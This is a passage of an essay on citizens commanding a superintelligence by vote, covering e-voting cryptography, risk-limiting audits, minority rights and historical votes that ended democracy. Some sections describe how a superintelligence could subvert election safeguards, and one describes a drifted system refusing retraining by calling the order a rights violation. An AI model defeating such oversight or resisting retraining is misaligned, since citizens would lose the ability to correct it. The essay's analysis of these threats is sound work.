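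- For a fake one, the citizen scans an envelope first and the machine then prints everything at once.

When the machine has to commit itself before seeing the envelope's code, it can answer correctly only if the credential is real. If it sees the code first, it can make up a matching answer for a fake credential. The printouts look alike, so only the person who watched the printing knows which credential is real, and she can't prove it to anyone.

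In a study with 150 people, 83% created a real credential and voted with it. Only 10% of participants without security training noticed and reported a dishonest machine, compared with 47% of those with training. Even at the 10% rate, a machine that cheated 50 people would have only about a 0.5% chance of going unreported. But officials would have to believe the few who reported it.

Counting a million ballots took about 25 hours on one large computer, slightly less time than Swiss Post's online voting system, which does not resist coercion. At that rate, counting 100 million ballots would take 104 days, or about a day if a hundred computers could divide the work evenly. With 312 votes held each year, those computers would rarely be idle.

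### Fake and duplicate voters

None of this helps if the electoral roll is full of invented people. *TRIP* (2025), the published version of the same research, says that its design cannot deal with a false roll. *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems* (2025) proposes a public log of every registration, change and deletion, with personal details encrypted. The log would make it hard to delete or alter voters' records secretly, but somebody must still check that the names belong to real people.

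A fairly small number of visits could do that. Suppose a proposal would lose by 48 million votes to 52 million, and somebody adds five million invented supporters to the roll. The proposal would then pass, but nearly one name in twenty would be false, so inspectors who tried to visit 100 people chosen at random from the roll would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one invented person. They could also stop people in the street and check that the roll includes them, which would reveal large-scale deletions.

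Proof of personhood aims to show that every account belongs to a different living person, without necessarily recording who that person is. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises so that nobody can sign up twice. (Digital minds that copy themselves are a separate difficulty, because each copy might be a real voter.) Another idea is a "pseudonym party", where everyone gathers in person at the same hour and leaves with one token, so nobody can collect a second one at another location. People could still sell their tokens, so Merino and colleagues suggest handing out fake ones at the same events to make the real ones harder to sell.

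### Estonia, Basel and a lost key

Estonia has let citizens vote online since 2005, and about half the votes in its 2023 parliamentary election were cast online. Voters identify themselves with a national ID card or a phone. They can vote online as often as they like, and only the last vote counts, so someone who voted under pressure can change their vote later. A paper vote overrides the online one.

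*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) doubts that voting again reduces coercion, because a coercer can wait until the last few minutes of voting or keep the voter's ID card until the election is over. Merino and colleagues add that Estonia gave up end-to-end verifiability to get this limited protection. One of the 21 computer scientists who signed Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026) notes in a comment that Estonians must trust the state to issue ID cards and count votes honestly. Estonia has held up well against frequent Russian cyberattacks, but that does not show that it could withstand a superintelligence.

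The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the people who design secure electronic voting systems, used one such system, Helios, for its own election in 2025. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that three trustees each held part of the key, and reading the result required all three parts. One trustee lost his, so the association had to annul the election.

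It then moved to a system in which any two of the three key parts are enough to decrypt the votes. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, decryption fails about 3% of the time when all three parts are needed and about 0.03% of the time when two are. But two trustees, rather than all three, can then secretly read people's votes. Under popular command, if decryption needed every trustee, a lost key would also leave the superintelligence's existing instructions in force, so any one trustee could block an expected change by "losing" a key.

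The canton of Basel-Stadt had a similar failure in the Swiss national vote of 8 March 2026. Switzerland allows online voting only as a trial for part of the electorate. According to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026), about 10,300 Basel citizens living abroad could vote online, and officials could not decrypt the 2,048 votes they received. The canton blamed a USB stick that held a key. The voting system itself was unaffected, according to an official statement quoted in Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026).

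The missing votes could not have changed the national results. But Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* (2026) reports that prosecutors found signs that made them suspect electoral fraud, and that Basel suspended its e-voting trial until the end of 2026. The political scientist Michael Hermann rejected the canton's defence, arguing that a voting system should be secure enough to make such human errors impossible. Other cantons have since reviewed how they decrypt votes. The Canton of Neuchâtel was still waiting for the findings of Basel's outside investigation when it wrote its review, *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026).

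### Why computer scientists prefer paper

The Princeton CITP statement argues that no known technology can make internet voting safe. Hostile software on phones, on servers or in election offices can change votes, and one attacker anywhere in the world can change a very large number of them. Stealing paper ballots on that scale takes many people, and some of them usually get caught.

They think end-to-end verification does too little about this, because few voters check their ballots and those who do cannot prove what they found. Suppose a proposal wins by 52 million votes to 48 million, but an attacker changes 2.1 million yes votes to no, so that it appears to lose. If 2% of voters check, about 42,000 people will discover the fraud. Officials have no way to tell them from 42,000 people who are lying because they dislike the result.

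Many election experts want voting systems to be software-independent, a term Ronald Rivest and John Wack introduced to mean that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper ballots that voters have marked or checked themselves make this possible, because people can compare them with the computer's reported result.

People can check an election result without counting every ballot. A risk-limiting audit examines a random sample and moves to a full hand count if the sample does not support the result strongly enough. The risk limit is the greatest chance that the audit will miss a wrong result. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result leads to a full hand count at least 95% of the time.

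Suppose the dam passes by 52% to 48% in the machine count. Auditors start with a score of 1 and draw paper ballots at random. They multiply the score by 1.04 (0.52 divided by 0.50) for every yes and by 0.96 (0.48 divided by 0.50) for every no. If the score reaches 20, they accept the result.

If the vote had really been a tie, half the ballots would raise the score by 4% and half would lower it by 4%, so the score would stay the same on average. If the dam had lost, the score would tend to fall. A score that does not rise on average has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, which gives the 5% risk limit. When the reported result is right, the number of ballots needed depends on the margin but hardly at all on the size of the country.

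| Reported result | Ballots examined on average |
|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | About 150 |
| 52% to 48% | About 3,800 |
| 50.5% to 49.5% | About 60,000 |

Newer auditing methods need fewer ballots. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) cuts the sample for a Florida contest with a margin of 1.24 points from 96,608 ballots to 46,563. Fuller, Harrison and Russell report in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) that about 1,200 ballots are enough at a margin of one point if auditors can compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of it. But auditors also need a count of the ballots in each box that doesn't rely on the machines. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in those counts about as large as the margin can make the audit worthless.

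The paper ballots themselves must be trustworthy too. *Auditing Elections* recommends checking that every ballot sent to a polling place came back, whether used, spoiled or blank. Officials should also photograph the seals on the boxes and have at least two people accompany any ballots that are not locked up under surveillance.

### When the attacker is a superintelligence

A superintelligence that reliably obeyed the public would have no reason to alter the public's votes. But citizens would need honest votes to correct it if an insider gained control of it or it turned out to be less obedient than its developers thought. Today's best AI systems can break into hardened test networks without human help. A superintelligence would presumably be better than any human at finding security flaws, and it might have written most of the software that voters, election offices and auditors use.

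If the superintelligence ran the network, it could see which device posted each ballot. Fake credentials would then protect people much less, because it would know, without decrypting anything, who had abstained and who had voted again after getting rid of a coercer.

Predicting votes is another way around secrecy. Juels and colleagues point out that no voting scheme can hide a person's vote from somebody who knows how everyone else voted, since it can be worked out from the total. Suppose a village of 1,000 voters publishes its own result, and one of them has defied an order to vote yes. If the system predicts the other villagers' votes with 90% accuracy, it will get about 100 wrong, too many for the total to reveal one act of defiance. If it is 99.99% accurate, it has a 90% chance of predicting all 999 correctly, and the total then shows that the remaining villager disobeyed.

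Publishing results only for districts of a million people would restore some uncertainty, because a system that predicted votes with 99.99% accuracy would still get about 100 of them wrong. But such a system would hardly need to see the ballots. Anyone using it could punish citizens for their predicted votes, so secrecy would protect only those whose votes it predicted wrongly.

The encryption might fail as well. The security proof for the original fake-credential scheme assumes that it is hard to tell $g^{ab}$ from a random value if you know $g$, $g^a$ and $g^b$ but not the secret numbers $a$ and $b$. Here $g$ is a suitably chosen number, and the powers are calculated in a particular kind of arithmetic. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard, and a large enough quantum computer would make it easy. Newer methods resist the known quantum attacks but also rely on problems that nobody has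 proved hard. The public list of ballots can also last forever, so a breakthrough in twenty years could reveal how people voted today.

Some cryptography does not depend on problems being hard to compute. For example, a key can be split into three shares so that any two restore it, but one alone reveals nothing about it, however much computing power an attacker has. The trustees still have to store their shares, and a share on a networked computer is only as safe as that computer.

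| Protection | What it depends on | What a superintelligence would need to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted ballots and fake credentials | Certain mathematical problems being hard | A fast way to solve them |
| Anonymous posting | Nobody seeing the whole network | Control of the network |
| A key divided among trustees | Separate devices and honest people | Access to enough of the shares |
| A voting booth | Walls | A hidden camera or sensor |
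| Paper ballots in sealed boxes | Seals, guards and witnesses | People or robots who can reach the boxes |
| An audit sample drawn with dice | Dice that people roll in public | A way to rig the dice |

The last three depend on physical objects and people watching them. A superintelligence could attack those too, particularly if it ran the factories that printed the ballots and made the seals. But it would have to act in thousands of places in front of witnesses, whereas one undiscovered software flaw could give it control of every online vote at once.

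### Hand counts for rare votes

A country of 100 million voters could count a single question by hand in an evening. Suppose it has 100,000 polling places with 1,000 voters each, and a team of four counts the ballots at each one. At ten seconds a ballot, each team would finish in just under three hours. The country would need 400,000 counters, or one voter in 250.

The totals would also need protection in transit, since a system that controlled the network could change them. Vote counters could read the result aloud, post a signed copy on the polling place door and send another by courier to a district office, where observers from different parties would add up the sheets. Anyone could then compare the published figure for their own polling place with the one on the door.

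People could plausibly count paper ballots by hand a few times a year, as often as the Swiss hold national votes. For 312 votes a year, they would have to count six evenings a week. Hand-counted paper therefore suits the questions on which a stolen vote would do the most damage, such as who may vote, who supplies the AI proxies, and whether to retrain the superintelligence.

Officials could use paper ballots to check online votes on other questions. After each vote closed, they could roll dice to choose 10,000 of the voters and ask them to vote again in a booth. Suppose the online count showed 52% in favour but true support was below 50%. About 98% of the time, fewer than 51% of the sample would vote yes, and the country could then hold the full vote again on paper. The sample checks would take about three million paper ballots a year, so each citizen would have to visit a booth roughly once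 in thirty years. Some people would refuse and some would change their minds, so a small gap between the two results would be weak evidence of tampering.

Paper ballots would probably protect the count better than they protected secrecy. Witnesses can confirm that nobody has opened a ballot box, but not whether the superintelligence has guessed how people voted. A citizen who believed it always knew might vote to please whoever controlled it, even when alone in the booth.

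## Protecting minorities from a majority that always wins

Even when votes are counted honestly, the same people can lose every time. Most people accept losing some votes because they expect to win others. A permanent minority can't expect this, because the same majority forms against it on nearly every question. Vatter and Danaci (2010), in *Mehrheitstyrannei durch Volksentscheide?*, define a minority more narrowly, as a group whose lasting traits, such as religion or origin, give it no chance of ever becoming the majority.

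Two hypothetical countries of 100 people each make 100 decisions, all by 60 votes to 40. In one, people change sides at random between questions, so each person wins about 60 times, and a person's chance of losing any particular ten votes in a row is about one in ten thousand. In the other, the same 60 people always vote together, so they win all 100 decisions and the other 40 people win none, even though the vote totals are the same in both countries.

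A proportional rule would give the fixed majority about 60 of the 100 decisions and the minority about 40. The average person would then get their way 52 times (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), down from 60 under majority rule.

### What softens defeat today

Minorities often survive hostile laws because enforcement is weak. Texas had a law against gay sex until 2003, but the police rarely used it. If the police notice one secret prayer meeting in a hundred, a group that meets weekly can expect to last about two years before they find it. A superintelligence told to stop such meetings would probably find the group in the first week.

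Minorities can also bargain in a parliament. Vatter and Danaci point out that a member can support a colleague's bill in return for help on a later one. Voters in a referendum can't easily make such deals, because millions of them vote in secret on one question at a time.

Even a group that never wins a vote has some power if the majority needs its labour, taxes or soldiers. Masley argues that democracy may depend on this economic interdependence, which AI could erode. If a superintelligence ran the farms and factories, the majority would lose far less by mistreating the people who used to work there.

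As a last resort, people can move to another town or country, and a government that drives out many of its taxpayers eventually suffers for it. But moving would not help much if one system carried out the same instructions everywhere, or if every other country had to do what the system's owner wanted.

### When Swiss voters decided who became Swiss

In the early 1990s, about four in five Swiss municipalities let local citizens vote on each foreign resident who applied for citizenship. Most held a show of hands at a public meeting. A few sent voters a leaflet describing the applicants and then held a secret ballot. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013) found in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* that an applicant's country of origin affected these ballots more than any other trait. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from northern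 and western Europe, while language skills made almost no difference.

In 2003 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship were unconstitutional. Applicants had a right to appeal a refusal, and voters in a secret ballot gave no reasons that a court could examine. Further rulings and new cantonal laws then forced about 600 municipalities to hand the decision to their elected councils.

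This let Hainmueller and Hangartner compare each municipality with itself before and after the change (*Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, 2019). They used data from about 1,400 municipalities between 1991 and 2009 and allowed for national trends. Under popular votes, about 2% of eligible foreigners became citizens each year. The switch to councils raised that rate by 1.2 percentage points, or about 60%, with a margin of error from 44% to 79%. By the third year the rate had more than doubled.

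The obvious alternative explanations don't fit the evidence. Better applicants could not have rushed to apply after the change, because applications took three to five years to reach a vote. The municipalities that switched had shown no unusual trend in the five years before they did so. The rate did not rise for people married to Swiss citizens, whose applications were decided by a federal office.

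Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained most. The switch made a large difference where many people voted for the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party, and almost none where few did. Councillors were probably about as prejudiced as the people who elected them, but they had to justify each refusal, and a court could overturn it. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, councils approved more applicants in the year after successful appeals, whereas voters did not react to appeals.

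The Swiss citizenship votes are the best evidence available on minorities under direct democracy, but they were decisions about named individuals, in which voters acted more like judges than lawmakers. The evidence suggests that requiring reasons and allowing appeals protected applicants more than having elected politicians decide. Under popular command, citizens could vote on the general rules for citizenship and leave each case to a panel that must give reasons. Swiss voters seem to have accepted a similar arrangement, since in 2008 they rejected an initiative to bring back ballot-box decisions (Kirchgässner 2015, *Direct Democracy*).

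### Minarets and the wider record

In November 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters approved a constitutional ban on building minarets. The country had four. The government and parliament had recommended a no vote. Several cantonal parliaments had rejected similar proposals as unconstitutional, so the sponsors turned to the national level, where no court could stop an initiative to amend the constitution. The rule requiring a majority of cantons didn't block it either, since the ban won 19.5 of the 23 cantonal votes.

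Fatin-Rouge Stefanini (2017), in *Referendums, Minorities and Individual Freedoms*, considers the ban directly incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, though Kirchgässner says lawyers disagree. The ban was one of four initiatives that Swiss voters passed between 2004 and 2014 despite apparent conflicts with the country's treaties. Voters in the canton of Ticino also banned face coverings in 2013, as Swissinfo's *Is the Swiss burka ban a tyranny of the majority?* reports, and Swiss voters approved a nationwide ban in 2021.

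Studies of popular votes on minority rights differ widely on how often minorities lose. *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (Gamble, 1997) examined three decades of American votes on issues such as fair housing, school desegregation and gay rights. Voters approved more than three-quarters of the citizens' initiatives that restricted civil rights, but only a third of initiatives and popular referendums in general. A 1998 study of 64 Swiss votes by Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette found that the results infringed minority rights in only about 30% of cases.

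Vatter and Danaci criticise Frey and Goette for using only 20 national votes, not explaining how they chose them, and taking the rest of their votes from the city and canton of Zurich. Vatter and Danaci compared the results of 193 national and cantonal votes between 1960 and 2007 with what parliament had wanted. Voters agreed with parliament 149 times. They overruled it to a minority's disadvantage 41 times and to a minority's advantage only three times.

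Much of the disagreement comes from researchers counting different kinds of proposals. Gamble's figure of three-quarters covers attempts to take rights away. In Vatter and Danaci's count, 164 of the 193 proposals would have extended rights, and nearly all the harm came from voters refusing to extend them. Voters rarely overruled parliament on the 29 proposals to cut rights.

Results also depended heavily on the minority involved. Voters blocked 42% of the proposals to extend foreigners' rights, but none of those for gay or disabled people. They approved all twelve cantonal proposals to recognise Christian or Jewish minorities and rejected the four where right-wing populists had warned that Muslims would benefit. Switzerland's French and Italian speakers have done much better. According to research by Christian Bolliger that Vatter and Danaci cite, they were outvoted as a group in well under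 10% of national ballots.

These counts don't prove that parliaments are safe for minorities. Matsusaka points out that state legislatures passed almost all the segregation laws in the American South, and that elected politicians interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. But a permanent minority in Mississippi could at least hope for help from Congress or the federal courts, and eventually got it.

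### Supermajorities and vetoes

The simplest remedy is to require a supermajority. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained how to choose the threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A higher threshold makes it less likely that others will impose a harmful decision on you, but it also makes agreement slower and more difficult. If the vote must be unanimous, any voter can hold out for a reward. The best threshold minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions and of reaching agreement, and Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why it should usually be 51%.

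The figures in this table are invented to show the trade-off.

| Votes needed | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if deciding costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50 | 10 | 60 | 51 |
| 67% | 25 | 20 | 45 | 27 |
| 90% | 5 | 60 | 65 | 11 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 | 20 |

A two-thirds rule is best at first. If AI mediators let people reach agreement with a tenth of the effort, the best threshold would rise to 90%. This is one way capable AI could make popular command safer for minorities, provided the mediators produced real agreement and did not simply talk people out of their objections.

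However, high thresholds protect whatever already exists. In the example with a fixed split of 60 to 40, neither side could pass anything under a two-thirds rule. The superintelligence would keep following its old instructions, which might be hurting the minority. A two-thirds rule would have stopped the minaret ban, but it would also have narrowly stopped Swiss women from getting the vote in 1971, when about 66% of the men voting said yes.

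A country can instead give a particular group a veto, but the group may use it against another group. In Northern Ireland's assembly, thirty members could demand that a measure win support from both unionists and nationalists. The Democratic Unionist Party used this rule in 2015 to block same-sex marriage after a narrow majority had voted for it.

### Saving votes and buying extra ones

Other voting rules let a minority win some decisions without blocking the rest. Under storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed in the early 2000s, everyone gets one vote for each decision but can save votes and cast several on a later decision.

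With five decisions to make, the 60 people in the majority have 300 votes and the 40 in the minority have 200. If the majority always casts 60 votes, the minority can skip two decisions and win the other three by casting at least 61 votes on each. But if the majority knows which decisions the minority cares about, it can save its own votes for those decisions and outvote the minority. Anyone who could use a superintelligence to predict the minority's plan would have a large advantage.

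Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl has promoted, gives everyone the same number of credits to spend on votes. Casting $v$ votes on one question takes $v^2$ credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and five take 25. Because each additional vote takes more credits than the one before, people have a reason to cast only as many as the question is worth to them.

Masley describes a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to build a mosque and would almost certainly lose a vote on it. Suppose opinion there is less one-sided, with 60 people mildly against the mosque and 40 strongly in favour. Each opponent spends 4 credits on two votes and each supporter spends 25 credits on five. The mosque wins by 200 votes to 120.

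The rule helps a minority only if its members care more strongly than the majority. For 40 people to outvote 60, each of them must cast more than 1.5 times as many votes as each opponent, which takes more than 2.25 times as many credits. In the mosque vote, the 40 would lose if their opponents cared just as strongly.

Collusion is a more serious weakness. Suppose Ana cares only about the mosque and Ben only about the dam, and each has 100 credits. If each spends everything on their own question, each question gets 10 votes. If they agree to put 50 credits each on both questions, each person casts about 7.1 votes per question, and each question gets 14.1. With $n$ people trading in this way across $n$ questions, each question gets $\sqrt{n}$ times as many votes, so 100 people colluding get ten times as many votes on each question for the same number of credits.

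A secret ballot makes such deals as risky as buying votes, but AI proxies could weaken that protection. They could find suitable partners in seconds and, if they could inspect one another's instructions, confirm that everyone had complied. The majority, which has more members, could also collude this way.

### Counting past defeats

Martin Lackner's perpetual voting gives extra weight to people who lost earlier votes, so they don't have to plan when to use their votes. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes the setting as a group of friends who choose a weekly activity together, knowing what everyone wanted in earlier weeks but not what they will want later.

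Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, study one simple version in which a person who has been on the winning side $w$ times gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{w+1}$$

With the fixed split of 60 to 40, the first five decisions go like this.

| Decision | Majority's total weight | Minority's total weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | Majority |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | Minority |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | Majority |
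| 4 | 20 | 20 | Majority, on a tie-break |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | Minority |

The majority has won three and the minority two. If nobody changes sides, the score after 100 decisions is exactly 60 to 40.

An agenda setter can exploit this version by adding questions that everybody agrees on. After 99 unanimous votes, everyone has 99 wins and a weight of one-hundredth. The majority then wins the next 50 contested votes before the minority catches up. A superintelligence could easily supply 99 popular proposals. Lackner has designed a more complicated rule, called Perpetual Consensus, that ignores unanimous votes, limits losing streaks and gives fixed groups their proportional share. Voters might find it hard to see why a particular option won under this rule.

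Some of the guarantees also become useless in a large country. Another simple rule adds one to a person's weight after each loss and resets it to one after a win. Lackner and Maly report that with $n$ voters, nobody can lose $2n-2$ votes in a row. With 100 million voters and 312 votes a year, that guarantee would allow a losing streak of more than 600,000 years. Large groups would do far better than this worst case, but somebody with unusual opinions might not.

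Perpetual voting also needs a record of how each person voted, which a secret ballot is meant to prevent. Cryptographers might be able to hide the weights, but that would make the count harder for ordinary people to check. Low turnout is another difficulty, because the rule cannot account for the wishes of people who don't vote. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes having artificial delegates stand in for them, which would bring back the problems of AI proxies.

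A more basic objection is that the rule counts all decisions equally. A minority could win on parks and street lighting but lose the vote on whether it may worship. An agenda setter could arrange this by bringing up the important questions when it was the majority's turn. The rule would also give turns to any 40% of voters who wanted to persecute somebody.

### Leaving decisions to smaller places

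Some disagreements don't need a single national answer. If a country has ten equal districts and its 40% minority lives in four of them, local votes let each group get the policy it wants in its own districts. French-speaking Swiss are rarely outvoted on things that matter to them, partly because their cantons run the schools.

Local autonomy doesn't help a minority spread evenly across the country, because it is outvoted in all ten districts. It can also make things worse, as it did for foreigners whose neighbours voted on their citizenship. A superintelligence could help by making it cheap to run different policies in different places, or even for different people in the same town. But policies on shared matters such as climate and defence would still have to be decided for the whole country.

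### Rights that the servant enforces by refusing

Around the time of the minaret vote, about 90% of Muslims in Switzerland were foreigners, so they could not vote. No way of weighting ballots would have protected them or the immigrants applying for citizenship. People without a vote can be protected only by limits on what voters may order, such as a ban on instructions that discriminate against a religion.

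An obedient superintelligence could enforce such a rule very effectively by refusing to act, but someone must decide what the rule forbids. Suppose voters order the system to stop the construction of any tower taller than ten metres, except on buildings more than a century old. The order doesn't mention religion, but in practice it spares the churches and bans the minarets. If the system obeys, the rule gives the minority little protection, but if it refuses, it overrules the majority on a question that reasonable people might answer differently.

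A superintelligence that made these judgements itself could veto the public's orders. It might use the veto well, and it could apply the same standard to every case, which human courts don't manage. But if it had drifted from what its developers intended, it could describe any unwelcome order, including one to retrain it, as a violation of somebody's rights. Citizens would then face the problem Dickens raised, since any way to override the refusal would also be open to a hostile majority.

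Human judges could do the interpreting instead. When an order seemed to violate a right, the system would pause, explain its doubts and wait for a court to rule, then follow the ruling even if it disagreed. A needless pause would usually do less harm than carrying out an unlawful order, so the system could refer cases quite freely. It should not be able to pause orders about its own retraining or replacement. Minorities should also be able to go to the court directly, in case the system missed a problem.

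Courts differ in how much power they have to check a majority. Kirchgässner compares Germany, where politicians can challenge a law before it has hurt anyone, with Switzerland, where only people directly affected can sue and the court cannot strike down federal laws. He thinks Germany's court may have too much power and Switzerland's too little. He would let Swiss courts check initiatives against human rights before the vote, but otherwise make them wait for an actual complaint. The check before the vote matters more with a superintelligence, which might carry out an order before anyone had time to sue.

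### Whether judges should have the last word

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to giving courts this power. In "The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review" (2006), he argues that people who take rights seriously still disagree about what those rights require, for example on abortion or hate speech. A society has to settle these disagreements somehow. Judges also settle them by majority vote, often five to four, so a court merely replaces millions of voters with nine. Waldron sees no good evidence that judges reach better answers, and he thinks the arrangement fails to respect everyone else's equal right to take part in the decision.

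Ronald Dworkin replied that majority rule has no special value unless the community treats each member as an equal. If the majority denies some people that status, its decision has no democratic authority over them, and a court that strikes it down does not undermine democracy. Dworkin also thought it unfair for a majority to judge whether it had violated someone's rights. Waldron answers that any final authority, including a supreme court, ends up judging its own power.

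The philosopher Thomas Christiano accepts much of Waldron's argument for equality but thinks it also limits majority rule. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that people owe obedience to democratic decisions because voting publicly treats them as equals. A group that always loses has little reason to believe it is being treated equally, so the majority has less authority over it. On this view, the principle that justifies counting votes equally also justifies protecting a permanent minority.

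Waldron limits his argument to societies where most people respect minority rights. He also distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake. The two groups can differ, because many people vote to protect rights they will never use. The danger is greatest when they are the same, as with a permanent minority. Christiano therefore seems to have the better argument where one group loses nearly everything, and Waldron where coalitions change and the disagreement is honest.

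Waldron's objection is stronger against a superintelligence than against judges. Judges are citizens who are appointed by other citizens and live under their own rulings. Nine people may not deserve the last word on what a right means, but it is even harder to justify giving it to a machine built to take instructions. A majority could, however, fill a human court with sympathetic judges. If that court wrongly approved an order, the superintelligence would carry it out, and the minority could no longer count on lazy police or a reluctant ship's crew to hinder it.

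## Votes that cannot be undone, including a vote to end popular command

People who lose a vote can usually try again, provided there is another vote and what they lost can be restored. A superintelligence could make far more decisions irreversible, including a decision to stop asking the public.

A decision is irreversible in practice when no later order can restore what it replaced within a time and at a price citizens would accept. A superintelligence would make some decisions easier to reverse. It might drain a reservoir and rebuild a flooded village in a month. But it could not bring back anyone who had drowned, and it could finish a harmful project before opponents collected the signatures for a second vote.

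Distance can also make an order final. Suppose citizens order the system to send self-copying machines to other stars at 99% of the speed of light, then change their minds a year later. The machines are by then 0.99 light years away, and a radio signal gains on them by only 0.01 light years a year, so the recall takes 99 years to reach them.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that later generations can no longer change. Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died and the successors quarrelled or had different goals. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could remove this limit by storing a ruler's goals exactly, keeping many copies and comparing them to correct errors. A regime might then last for millions of years.

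### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible project needs a larger expected benefit to be justified than a reversible one. Suppose citizens can dam a valley now or wait ten years to decide. Building now earns 10 billion in the first decade. After that, there is an even chance that the dam earns another 80 billion and an even chance that it ruins the wells downstream and loses 60 billion. Ten years of measurements would reveal which of these would happen.

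| Plan | First decade | Later, if the wells survive | Later, if the dam ruins them | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 80 | −60 | 20 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

Anyone who compares only the first two plans will build. But waiting is worth twice as much, because it gives up 10 billion to avoid an even chance of losing 60. If delay costs $b$, and there is a probability $p$ of a loss $L$, waiting is better whenever

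$$b < pL$$

The 80 billion doesn't affect the choice, since citizens get it under either plan. If they could remove the dam for free after ten years, building now would be worth 50 billion, which is better than waiting.

Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime, and sometimes the delay itself does permanent harm, as when patients die before a cure arrives. In construction, though, waiting would do less harm because a superintelligence could build faster. If it could build in a month a dam that used to take ten years, citizens could study the valley for nine years and still have the dam sooner. A vote to end popular command has an unusually large $L$, because citizens would also lose the power to correct later mistakes.

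### How Athens voted away its democracy

The Athenians voted to give up their democracy in 411 BC. They had lost their forces in Sicily two years earlier, their allies were in revolt, and Persia was helping to pay for Sparta's fleet. According to Thucydides, the politician Peisander told the Assembly that Athens could win Persia over if it recalled the exiled general Alcibiades and gave up its existing form of democracy. When people protested, he asked each of them what other hope the city had, and none could name one. He added that they could always change the constitution back. Thucydides writes that the people gave in because they were afraid and because they expected to change it back later.

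The deal with Persia soon collapsed, but the plotters carried on. Their supporters murdered a leading democrat, Androcles, and several others. The Council and the Assembly still met, but the plotters supplied the speakers and checked the speeches in advance. Nobody knew who belonged to the plot, so people thought it was larger than it was and were afraid to confide in their neighbours.

The decisive meeting took place at Colonus, more than a mile outside the city, while a Spartan army occupied a fort in Athenian territory. Some historians suspect that the location kept away poorer citizens, who had no armour. A drafting committee first proposed letting anyone move any proposal, with heavy penalties for prosecuting him under the *graphe paranomon*, the procedure against unlawful decrees. With that safeguard gone, the plotters proposed a ruling council of Four Hundred, which would summon a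 larger body of five thousand citizens whenever it saw fit. The meeting approved the plan without anyone speaking against it. The Four Hundred never summoned the five thousand. Under the plan, the citizens could regain power only with the council's consent, like the sovereign Hobbes later described who cannot wake until his deputy agrees.

The Four Hundred ruled for about four months. The sailors of the main fleet, at Samos, rejected the new government and elected their own generals. After Athens lost the island of Euboea, a vital source of supplies, citizens met on the Pnyx and deposed the Four Hundred, and full democracy returned in 410. The Athenians recovered their democracy largely because thousands of armed citizens were across the Aegean, out of the plotters' reach. If the Four Hundred had commanded an obedient superintelligence, the fleet would have been little help.

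### The Napoleonic plebiscites

In France, the two Napoleons held votes to approve power that, in most cases, they had already taken.

| Year | What voters had to approve | Official result, yes to no |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | A constitution already in force | 3.0 million to 1,562 |
| 1802 | Napoleon as consul for life | 3.6 million to about 8,000 |
| 1804 | A hereditary throne for his family | 3.6 million to about 2,600 |
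| 1851 | His nephew Louis-Napoleon's authority, and power to write a constitution | 7.4 million to 0.6 million |
| 1852 | Restoring the Empire | 7.8 million to 0.25 million |
| 1870 | The liberal reforms since 1860, and a revised constitution | 7.4 million to 1.6 million |

The first three votes used open registers, where anyone could see who had voted no. The interior ministry, under Napoleon's brother Lucien, also invented votes. The historian Claude Langlois checked the records in 1972 and found that about 1.5 million people had voted yes in 1800, half the official figure.

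Louis-Napoleon was the elected president, and the constitution barred him from a second term. He dissolved parliament by force on 2 December 1851, arrested its leaders and put about a third of the country under martial law before holding his plebiscite. But he was popular with many voters. He restored the right to vote to roughly three million men whom parliament had excluded, and many property owners feared a socialist rising. A majority against him would have left France with no working government, so he had the advantage of an agenda setter whose voters have a strong reason to avoid the status quo.

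The wording mattered most in 1804 and 1870. In 1804, the Senate had already made Napoleon emperor when voters were asked about the succession, so they could not vote against the Empire itself. In 1870, a republican who liked the liberal reforms could support them only by endorsing the emperor. Fear and control of information probably mattered more in the other votes, because the majorities were so large that fairer wording would not have changed the results.

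Both French emperors lost power through military defeat, the second four months after winning 82% of the vote. A ruler with a superintelligence would be much harder to defeat.

### Whether a people may give up its vote

A people may not have the right to give up popular command, even after an honest vote. John Stuart Mill considered the individual case in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should normally let adults make their own bargains, out of respect for their liberty, but he made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free", because the sale gives up all later use of the liberty that is the reason for respecting his choices.

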